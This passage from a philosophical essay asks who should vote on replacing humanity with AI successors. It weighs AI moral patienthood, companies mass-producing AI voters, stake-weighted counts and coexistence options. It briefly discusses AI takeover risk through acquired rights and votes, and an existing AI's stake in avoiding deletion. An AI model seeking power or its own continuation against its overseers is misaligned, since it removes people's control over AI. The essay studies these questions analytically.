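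Legal personhood and the vote are separate matters, since companies are legal persons and hardly ever vote in public elections. But if being subject to a decision means having legal duties, a legislature that refuses to give AI systems such duties also removes their claim to vote. Nothing is wrong with this if AI systems have no claim to begin with, but if they do, a legislature elected only by human beings has denied it without having to consider it.

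Public attitudes could change. The specialists' median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, 60% of citizens would believe that such minds existed. They expected half of citizens to support protecting them from harm and 30% to support civil rights that went further.

### What existing AI beings would have at stake

If any existing AI beings are moral patients, they have the same kind of claim under the all-affected principle as living people, because they exist before the vote and its result could make them better or worse off. Someone would then have to work out what they stand to gain or lose, and the answer may surprise people who assume that AI systems would favour replacement.

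Replacing humanity might not benefit existing AIs. The successors could be newer systems with little use for today's models. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour erasing obsolete minds and running better ones on the same hardware. That pressure could continue after replacement. An existing AI that wanted to keep running might do better if humanity remained and had promised to preserve it. But if people treated it badly and the successors would not, it would have a strong interest in replacement.

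An AI being's stake in a decision depends partly on what we count as one AI being. A model is a large file of numbers. A company can run many copies of it at once, and each copy can hold separate conversations.

| What counts as one AI being | Number of voters | How long its interests could last |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | One for each model | For as long as anyone runs or stores it |
| A running copy | As many as the hardware can run | Until somebody shuts it down |
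| A single conversation | Many millions a day | Often a few minutes |

If each conversation were a separate being, there would be an enormous number of candidates for membership, but almost none would have a stake in a transition that took decades. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that a being that lasted a few minutes could perhaps be sentient but is much less likely to be a person, because the moral powers develop and operate over a life. If each model were a single being, its stake could be large, but there might be only a few hundred voters. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a middle view in which related copies might share rights and responsibilities, just as we hold a person responsible for what they did years ago.

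These questions don't arise for human voters, because each person has one body and cannot divide or merge. An AI system might split into a thousand copies, let each learn something different, and then merge them again. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's approach as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because it tries to adapt human rights to beings that don't fit the underlying concepts. That may be right, but running an election still requires deciding what to count.

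### Manufacturing voters

Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied exactly and very quickly, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and another eighteen years to reach voting age. If digital minds were citizens with equal votes, they would soon be a large enough majority to control property law and public spending. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

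If every copy of an AI system had a vote, reversing the result of a vote on replacement could be cheap. Suppose all 5.9 billion living adults vote and reject replacement by 60% to 40%, a margin of 1.18 billion votes. A company that favoured replacement could reverse the result by running slightly more than 1.18 billion copies of one system. If it cost one cent to run a copy for long enough to vote, the company would spend about $12 million. A company on the other side could do the same, and the result would depend on which company had more computers.

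Weighting votes by stakes would exclude copies that existed only on polling day, since they would have nothing to gain or lose. But the developer could design the stakes as well. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which a digital mind might benefit far more than a person from the same resources, such as feeling more intense pleasure or thinking much faster. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 10,000 years in ten calendar years, around 200 times as long as a typical 30-year-old has left to live. If the vote on replacement decided whether that mind kept running, its stake would be very large.

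A developer could also build a mind that would flourish only if replacement won the vote. Its interest in the result would be real, so the proportionality principle would give it votes. A company that offers people luxury in return for being the last generation also gives them a stake in the result, but it at least needs voters who already exist and can refuse the offer.

Bostrom and Shulman say that designing what a mind wants is not always wrong. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties before birth, but Bostrom and Shulman think AI is different because a programmer has to give it some goals and has no natural default to leave in place. That may justify giving an AI a kind character, but it doesn't make the AI's vote independent of the person who gave it that character.

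In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) give three reasons why an AI's consent to how its makers treat it might be worth little. The AI cannot consent in advance to the training that makes it inclined to consent. Developers may have deceived it during safety tests, so it may not be well informed. Because training keeps changing it, its agreement at one stage does not show that it would still agree later. The same reasons would weaken an AI's consent to a political result.

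There are reasons to let AI systems vote even if they have no stake in the outcome. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks whether they might vote better than people in some settings, because they can process more information and may avoid some human biases. He also considers objections, including that people might manipulate such systems and that citizens must be able to hold decision-makers accountable. If a vote on replacement were a search for the right answer, as Tännsjö proposes, AI systems might help find it. But extra copies of the same model would add little, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

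### Remedies and what they cost

Shulman and Bostrom test any restriction on digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They expect that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would soon limit births, perhaps by setting quotas or making would-be parents post a bond to cover the baby's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might require the person who made the copies to share their own voting power with them.

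This sharing rule works well against exact copying. If a system with one vote made a billion copies of itself, each would have only a billionth of a vote. But the rule may be unfair to copies whose lives diverge. Suppose a woman made nine copies of herself and all ten lived apart for thirty years. They might have different friends, jobs and politics, and each would have as much at stake in humanity's future as any other person, but only a tenth of a vote. Applying the rule also requires a way to tell a copy from a new individual. A developer could avoid the rule by training each system slightly differently, unless all of that developer's systems had to share one vote.

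Limiting the number of minds that anyone may create would avoid unequal votes, but it would restrict reproduction, which most societies treat as a basic freedom. Officials would also have to monitor private computers to enforce the limit. Bostrom and Shulman accept such monitoring, mainly because people could also hide abuse of digital minds inside a computer. Every country with enough hardware would have to cooperate, because any country that didn't could supply the extra voters.

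Organisers could close the register to any AI being created after they announced the vote. This rule would be simple and would remove the incentive to create voters at the last minute, but a company that expected a vote could create them years earlier. The rule would also exclude beings whose interests were as real as those of beings created a day earlier. A trustee could still represent a baby born after the announcement, so the rule would treat AI beings differently from humans.

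Shulman and Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion is that people might create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to protect human beings and would build the next generation of minds to want the same. This might make coexistence more stable than any law could. But it would also manufacture voters, and a successionist could fairly ask why it is acceptable to design a majority that favours humanity but not one that favours replacement. One answer is that, unlike replacement, coexistence leaves the question open. That is a reason to prefer a majority that favours humanity, but it does not make its votes any more independent.

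### The case that exclusion wrongs an AI

Bradley and Saad argue against exclusion through an imagined character, Emma. She is a whole-brain emulation, a computer system that copies the structure of a human brain, built from scans of thousands of volunteers. She can think and suffer. She lives under laws and economic rules like anyone else, but may not vote, own property or make contracts. Her makers do not let her develop political opinions, because those opinions might annoy customers. Bradley and Saad think this treatment plausibly wrongs her, because a rational agent with her capacities has a significant interest in having a say over arrangements that affect her.

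The case for giving Emma a vote is especially strong if her situation is like that of a living voter. A mother of two might have her brain emulated, and the emulation might remember raising the children and care about them as much as she does. If the mother may vote on whether humanity continues, it is hard to say why the emulation may not. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They ask whether favouring human beings over their digital equals would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. That comparison applies better to emulations than to language models, which may be different enough from us to make different treatment reasonable.

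Appeals to community do not justify excluding every AI either. Most states give more help to their own citizens than to strangers, and someone might defend a human-only electorate on similar grounds. But as Shulman and Bostrom observe, digital minds might work beside us as administrators, advisers or assistants, and we could come to know them far better than we know people on the other side of the world.

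### The case for a human-only electorate

The simplest argument for a human-only electorate is that only humans have anything at stake. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 65.8% of respondents said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because humans are affected and AI is not. Respondents were considering AI as a ruler rather than as one voter among billions, but the reasoning also applies to voting. It supports excluding AI systems only as long as they have nothing at stake, and it would favour including an AI that could suffer, because that AI would be affected.

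There is also a safety argument against letting AI systems vote on replacement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people some rights, such as rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a gradual or sudden takeover easier by giving AIs more legitimate power. A vote on replacement would be an example, since it could give AI systems part of the control over humanity's future before people had decided whether to hand over that control.

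The argument from manufacture is that nobody should gain votes by making voters. Courts in several countries have cancelled new shares that company directors issued to win a contested vote. The directors were at fault because they used their power over the electorate to choose the result, regardless of the new shareholders' character. A company that built a billion AI voters would be using the same kind of power to decide a vote that affects all of humanity.

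But the analogy is imperfect, because a court can give the new shareholders their money back, whereas an AI being with interests would simply lose its say because of something its maker did. We also do not apply the principle to parents. Families often pass on their politics, and nobody reduces the votes of people with many siblings. But parents cannot choose how many adult voters they will have next week or how those voters will think, and grown children often disagree with them. The objection is therefore strongest when a maker controls both the number of voters and their opinions. It would be much weaker for a small number of AI beings who had existed for years, had been free to revise their values, and had come to disagree with their makers.

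Some people would avoid the problem by not making such beings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a wide range of organisations endorsed in 2026. It opposes legal personhood for AI and adds that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". The second demand makes the first much easier to defend, since denying personhood to a being that doesn't deserve it wrongs nobody. But if developers ignored the second demand, enforcing the first would deny personhood to beings that did deserve it.

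The risk of error also favours excluding existing AI beings from this vote. If humanity continued, a later electorate could admit them, but nobody could undo replacement. Waiting could still harm an AI that people were mistreating or about to delete. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing enough information about the most advanced systems to restore them later, and think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the systems' running costs on this. Storage would protect an AI from permanent loss while people worked out whether it had a claim, but it would not prevent suffering in the meantime.

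A human veto might be better than a human-only electorate. Replacement would need a majority among human voters, however AI beings voted. Existing AI beings could vote separately, with the power to block replacement but not to impose it. This would protect them if the successors planned to scrap them, and a company could not pass replacement by making more AI voters. A company could still block replacement by making more of them, which matters to anyone who thinks replacement would be a great good. AI beings who wanted replacement could also complain that their votes could only block it. These drawbacks seem acceptable for now, given how little anyone knows about what such beings want, or whether they want anything.

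### AI successors

AI successors are in a very different position, because they would exist only if the vote approved replacement. The non-identity argument applies to them as it does to future human beings, so only successors whose lives were miserable would have a complaint about the result. A trustee for successors might therefore focus more on the risk of misery than on how happy they might be.

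If future human beings get a trustee because never existing would deprive them of a good life, it is hard to refuse one to AI successors. But we know that future people would be moral patients, while successors might feel nothing. The potential of machines to become persons does not strengthen the successors' claim. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* compares AI with embryos, and notes that the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. If potential is the test, the article suggests, AI might qualify too. But embryos and AI systems that could develop further already exist, whereas successors are so far only part of a plan. Bostrom and Shulman add that the possibility of turning a thing into a person is not enough to give it special status, so boulders would not gain that status if someone invented a way to make a superintelligence out of one.

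Giving votes to successors would also let a company gain votes by promising to build AI beings, without having to build them first. A proposal for a billion successors would carry a billion votes, and the company could raise that to a trillion by changing the number in the proposal. Discounting the votes for uncertainty would not help much. If officials thought a trillion successors had a 1% chance of being sentient and gave each a hundredth of a vote, the successors would still have 10 billion votes, more than one for every living person.

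Successors would have a better claim under the all-subjected principle, but only over part of the decision. Suppose the replacement law required them to care for the last human beings and preserve human libraries. These duties would bind the successors for decades, so they could fairly ask for a say in them. They could have that say once they existed, by debating and changing the rules. That would worry the last human beings, who would be relying on the successors to keep promises that earlier voters had made on the successors' behalf. But being bound by these duties would not give the successors a claim to vote on whether they should be created.

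The successors' case looks weaker still if the ballot includes coexistence. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humanity, giving them all to digital minds that benefit enormously from them, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to people. They argue that the third option is almost as good as the second for someone who wants as much well-being as possible. It could also be at least 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich. On those figures, replacing humanity instead of coexisting with it would gain the digital minds only the last 0.01% of resources, while humanity would lose everything. As Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, the hard part is finding an arrangement that ensures a much larger and faster population keeps the bargain.

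## The same vote counted under different memberships

Living adults, children, future humans and AI successors all have some claim to take part in a vote on replacement, but philosophers dispute every claim except the adults'. Suppose officials count one worldwide vote five times, including a different set of voters each time. The figures are illustrative, and only the numbers of adults and children are realistic.

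| Group | Members (billions) | Position on replacement | Stake of each | Weighted votes (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in favour | 3.5 | For | 1 | 3.5 |
| Adults opposed | 2.5 | Against | 3 | 7.5 |
| Children | 2 | Against | 3 | 6 |
| Future human beings | 100 | Against | 50 | 5,000 |
| AI successors | 1,000 | For | 50 | 50,000 |

Trustees vote for everyone except the adults. Living people have small stakes because a peaceful replacement would leave most of each life intact. The last two groups have much larger stakes. Officials in this example count never existing as zero, so each member of these groups has a stake equal to the whole value of a good life, 50 on this scale. Officials who thought nobody loses by never existing would leave both groups out. The example omits existing AI beings because nobody could estimate their stakes even roughly.

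### Five counts of one ballot

| Who votes | For (billions) | Against (billions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one vote each | 3.5 | 2.5 | Approved |
| Adults, weighted by stake | 3.5 | 7.5 | Rejected |
| Adults and children, weighted | 3.5 | 13.5 | Rejected |
| Also future human beings, weighted | 3.5 | 5,013.5 | Rejected |
| Also AI successors, weighted | 50,003.5 | 5,013.5 | Approved |

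Replacement wins the first count, loses the next three, and wins the last by about ten to one, although nobody changes their mind.

The dispute over equal and proportional votes matters only when adults vote alone. If trustees also vote for children, replacement loses by 4.5 to 3.5 even with one vote each. Under the same rule, it loses by 104.5 to 3.5 when future human beings are added, and wins by 1,003.5 to 104.5 when AI successors are added too.

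The fourth count, which admits future human beings but not AI successors, needs a special defence. Someone who thinks that human beings lose by never existing needs a separate reason to deny that successors do, such as doubt about whether they would feel anything. Officials could weight the successors' votes by the probability that they would have feelings. At 10%, those votes would shrink to 5,000 billion and replacement would lose by 5,013.5 billion to 5,003.5 billion. At 11%, it would win comfortably.

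The number of successors matters just as much. There are 5,013.5 billion votes against replacement and 3.5 billion from adults in favour, so the successors would need to cast more than 5,010 billion votes for replacement to win. At 50 votes each, that takes more than 100.2 billion successors. Raising the planned number from 100 billion to 101 billion would therefore change the result from a loss to a win.

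A thousand billion successors is an invented figure, but some specialists expect digital minds to multiply on that scale. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked 67 specialists how long after the first digital mind it would take for digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of a given number of people. The median answers were five years for a billion people and ten for a trillion. These forecasts are shaky. Among respondents who thought the trillion mark would ever be reached, the average answer was about 500 years. The survey told everyone to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and its sample probably overrepresented people who consider the subject important.

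The respondents also disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives on balance. Trustees for successors with miserable lives would vote against replacement. If 45% of the successors had lives as bad as the others' were good, replacement would lose 27,513.5 to 27,503.5.

Officials would also have to decide how far ahead to look. At today's birth rate, 100 billion future people would take roughly 770 years to be born. If that rate continued for 7,700 years, there would be 1,000 billion of them. Their votes would cancel those of the successors, and the living would decide the matter by 13.5 to 3.5. But *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) notes that the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years. A longer period would also leave time for more successors.

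### The vote as a sum of welfare

The last count is so lopsided because votes weighted by stakes rank the options by total welfare, according to the theorem behind the weighted majority rule. Counting never existing as zero welfare brings everyone who might live into that total.

The example confirms this. Suppose each living person's life is worth 50 if humanity continues, and replacement would raise this to 51 for the adults in favour and lower it to 47 for everyone else alive. Continuation would produce 400 billion units of welfare for the living and 5,000 billion for future humans, or 5,400 billion in all. Replacement would produce 390 billion for the living and 50,000 billion for the successors, or 50,390 billion in all. The difference is 44,990 billion, the same as the margin in the last count.

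Tännsjö foresaw that such a vote would carry out total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare. He adds in a footnote that it would do so fully only if sentient beings other than humans also had representatives. The final count meets that condition for AI successors if they are sentient, though Tännsjö does not mention AI.

Under the assumptions of the final count, the result can be worked out without a vote, because the living have only 17 billion of the 55,017 billion votes, or about 0.03%. Even if all eight billion of them opposed replacement, each would need a stake of more than 5,625 to defeat it, which is more than the value of a hundred good lives. The result is effectively decided before the vote, when officials choose whom to admit and how many possible lives to expect.

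Baum finds the same problem in proposals to build AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. The designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and they cannot leave these decisions to the system because it cannot start without them. One of Baum's examples is close to replacement. If humanity would prefer to stay human and a very powerful AI is carrying out humanity's wishes, whether technologically enhanced "posthumans" ever exist could depend on whether the designers told the AI to count posthumans' wishes.

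People could also influence the result by changing the population. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to alter a society in order to alter its combined values. A government that favoured replacement could discourage births for some years before the vote. If this halved the forecast number of future humans to 50 billion, replacement would need only 50.2 billion successors to win.

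Giving the preferred answer in the table is not a good reason to choose a membership. In his 2020 paper, Baum compares excluding AIs merely because they would outvote humans to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. The comparison is fair if the prospect of losing is the only reason for the exclusion. It does not apply to someone who excludes future AIs because they think never existing is no loss, since that reason also excludes future humans and does not depend on how anyone would vote.

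### Adding coexistence to the ballot

So far the ballot has offered only two options. Suppose it also offers coexistence. Valuing that option at 99.99% of a good life for successors and 90% for future human beings, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, gives these illustrative figures:

| Group | Continuation | Coexistence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in favour of replacement | 50 | 51 | 51 |
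| Adults opposed | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| Children | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| Future human beings | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| AI successors | 0 | 49.995 | 50 |

The adults who favour replacement want the benefits of AI successors and do not mind whether people remain. For simplicity, the example assumes that the same future people exist under continuation and coexistence, and the same AI beings under coexistence and replacement. In reality, the individuals would differ between outcomes, but the margins would not change, because the rule only adds up welfare.

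If officials measure stakes separately for each pair of options, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey require, each successor has 50 units at stake in the choice between continuation and replacement, but only 0.005 in the choice between coexistence and replacement. The weighted votes, in billions, are then:

| Who votes | Continuation v coexistence | Coexistence v replacement | Continuation v replacement | Winner |
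|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2.5–3.5 | 5–0 | 7.5–3.5 | Coexistence |
| Adults and children | 4.5–3.5 | 9–0 | 13.5–3.5 | Continuation |
| Also future human beings | 504.5–3.5 | 4,509–0 | 5,013.5–3.5 | Continuation |
| Also AI successors | 504.5–49,998.5 | 4,509–5 | 5,013.5–50,003.5 | Coexistence |

Who gets to vote still determines whether continuation or coexistence wins, but replacement now loses to coexistence whichever membership is used. Replacement won the earlier count that included AI successors only because the ballot left out coexistence, which is almost as good for the successors and far better for people.

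It also depends on weighting votes separately for each pair of outcomes. Tännsjö tentatively suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference the possible outcomes could make to them. Each voter would have one weight for the whole ballot, so each successor would vote with a weight of 50 even when choosing between two futures that are nearly identical for it. Replacement would beat coexistence by 50,000 to 5,013.5, and future humans would lose 4,500 billion units of welfare so that successors could gain five billion. Replacement would also win, by 1,000 to 104.5, if each voter had one vote.

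Coexistence has a fairly wide margin for error against replacement, and would win as long as sharing the world lowered the value of each successor's life by less than about 4.5 units, or 9%. It is more vulnerable against continuation because it might not last. If only adults voted and they believed coexistence had more than a 20% chance of turning into replacement, the opponents' stakes would grow enough for continuation to win. This fear would not help replacement, because people who want humanity to survive would still prefer risky coexistence to certain replacement.

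### Rules for an unsettled membership

Organisers who could not agree on the membership might instead count each group separately and require a majority in all of them. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* allows for a similar double majority when a territory with a large national minority votes on self-government, so that the proposal must win both there and in the country as a whole. Many power-sharing constitutions give each main community a veto, which stops majorities from persistently outvoting minorities, as *Vetoes, Deadlock and Deliberative Umpiring* explains.

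Replacement would fail this test because trustees for children and for future human beings would reject it. Continuation would fail too, since most adults and all the successors prefer replacement. When neither option can win every group, the default goes ahead, and here that is continuation. A successionist could fairly say that the choice of default had settled the question.

The result also depends on how organisers group the voters. Suppose they divide the six billion adults into three regions of two billion. If the 3.5 billion supporters are split evenly among them, replacement wins in all three. If 1.9 billion supporters live in one region and 0.8 billion in each of the others, it wins in only one.

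Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, shows how hard it is to stop the grouping of voters from affecting the result. The paper considers rules that find the preference of each block of voters and then combine the blocks according to their size. With two options, if such a rule must give the same result however the blocks are drawn, and must choose any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes, it has to give one option priority, so that this option wins if even one person prefers it. Mori suggests reading this as protection for the status quo. If continuation had priority, a single objector could stop replacement, which is what people demand when they ask for the consent of all humanity. But the theorem equally permits a rule that lets a single supporter impose replacement. Showing which option deserves priority takes a further argument,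 such as that nobody could reverse replacement.

A veto can be conditional. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), voters rank the options and state which ones they could accept. A coalition can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer enough other options to it, with larger coalitions needing fewer. A coalition with 60% of the voters must prefer more than 40% of the options to the one it blocks, while a coalition with 10% must prefer more than 90%. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1981 that if a rule gives groups more blocking power than their share of the voters, every option will sometimes be blocked.

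Among the eight billion living people in the example, the 56% who oppose replacement could block it because they prefer both other options. The 44% who favour replacement could block continuation for the same reason. Neither side could block coexistence, because the opponents prefer only continuation to it and the supporters prefer no option to it. Coexistence would therefore be the only option left, even if the children were left out.

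This attractive result no longer holds if possible beings can vote. AI successors would make up 90% of the voters and could block continuation, as well as coexistence if they were unwilling to accept it. All the humans opposed to replacement, including the unborn, would make up about 9% and could not block any option.

A stricter rule would require approval under every defensible membership. Replacement fails this rule because it wins only two of the original five counts. The rule is more useful for eliminating options than for choosing one. No option wins all four three-way contests, but replacement loses to coexistence in each, so organisers could drop it without deciding whether children, the unborn or AI successors belong to the demos.

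This rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide which memberships are defensible. Besides the all-affected and all-subjected principles, Valentini lists affinity, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. Affinity would usually favour a human electorate, though a successionist might claim that AI systems raised on human writing share our culture. Every membership added to the list makes approval harder, and even the most eccentric electorate could block it. A successionist could use this to stop organisers from eliminating replacement, by adding an electorate made up only of successors, who would prefer replacement to coexistence.

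Organisers could instead assign each membership a probability of being right and average the results. Suppose they consider only two memberships. Replacement loses by 10 billion votes if only the living vote, and wins by 44,990 billion if everyone who might live is represented. On average, it wins if the second membership has more than a 1 in 4,500 chance of being right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this problem fanaticism, because a theory that hardly anyone believes can dominate a decision if the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

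Their alternative is a moral parliament, an idea Bostrom (2009) had sketched informally. It is for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which gives even a majority a reason to compromise with a minority.

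The same method could represent rival memberships. Suppose the parliament has 100 delegates:

| Membership represented | Delegates | Vote when there are two options |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, one vote each | 30 | Replacement |
| Living people, weighted | 40 | Continuation |
| Living and future human beings, weighted | 20 | Continuation |
| Everyone, including AI successors, weighted | 10 | Replacement |

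Continuation leads by 60 to 40, but its delegates believe that replacement has a 40% chance. For delegates who represent only living people, that risk is an expected loss of four billion units of welfare, compared with a loss of one billion under coexistence. For those who also represent future human beings, the losses are 2,004 billion and 501 billion. Both groups therefore expect to lose less by offering coexistence, which is the other 40 delegates' first choice, so all 100 might vote for it.

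That assumes the delegates keep their promises. The 60 could put coexistence on the ballot, wait for the other 40 to switch to it, and then vote for continuation and win. The outcome would depend on whether deals are binding, and Newberry and Ord say they leave many such procedures open. They think specifying a complete parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also acknowledge that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as majority votes sometimes do.

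Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a simpler compromise for donors who are unsure which moral theory is right. A donor can split the money between the charities that different theories recommend, in proportion to their confidence in each theory. Organisers could divide the world's resources between people and AI beings in the same way, but humanity either survives or goes extinct, so a proportional division would always be some form of coexistence.

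Dividing seats or resources by confidence makes sense for a donor, who can rely on their own beliefs. But in a worldwide vote, eight billion people have different degrees of confidence in each membership, and before averaging them, organisers would have to decide whether to count the opinion of a 15-year-old or an AI system.
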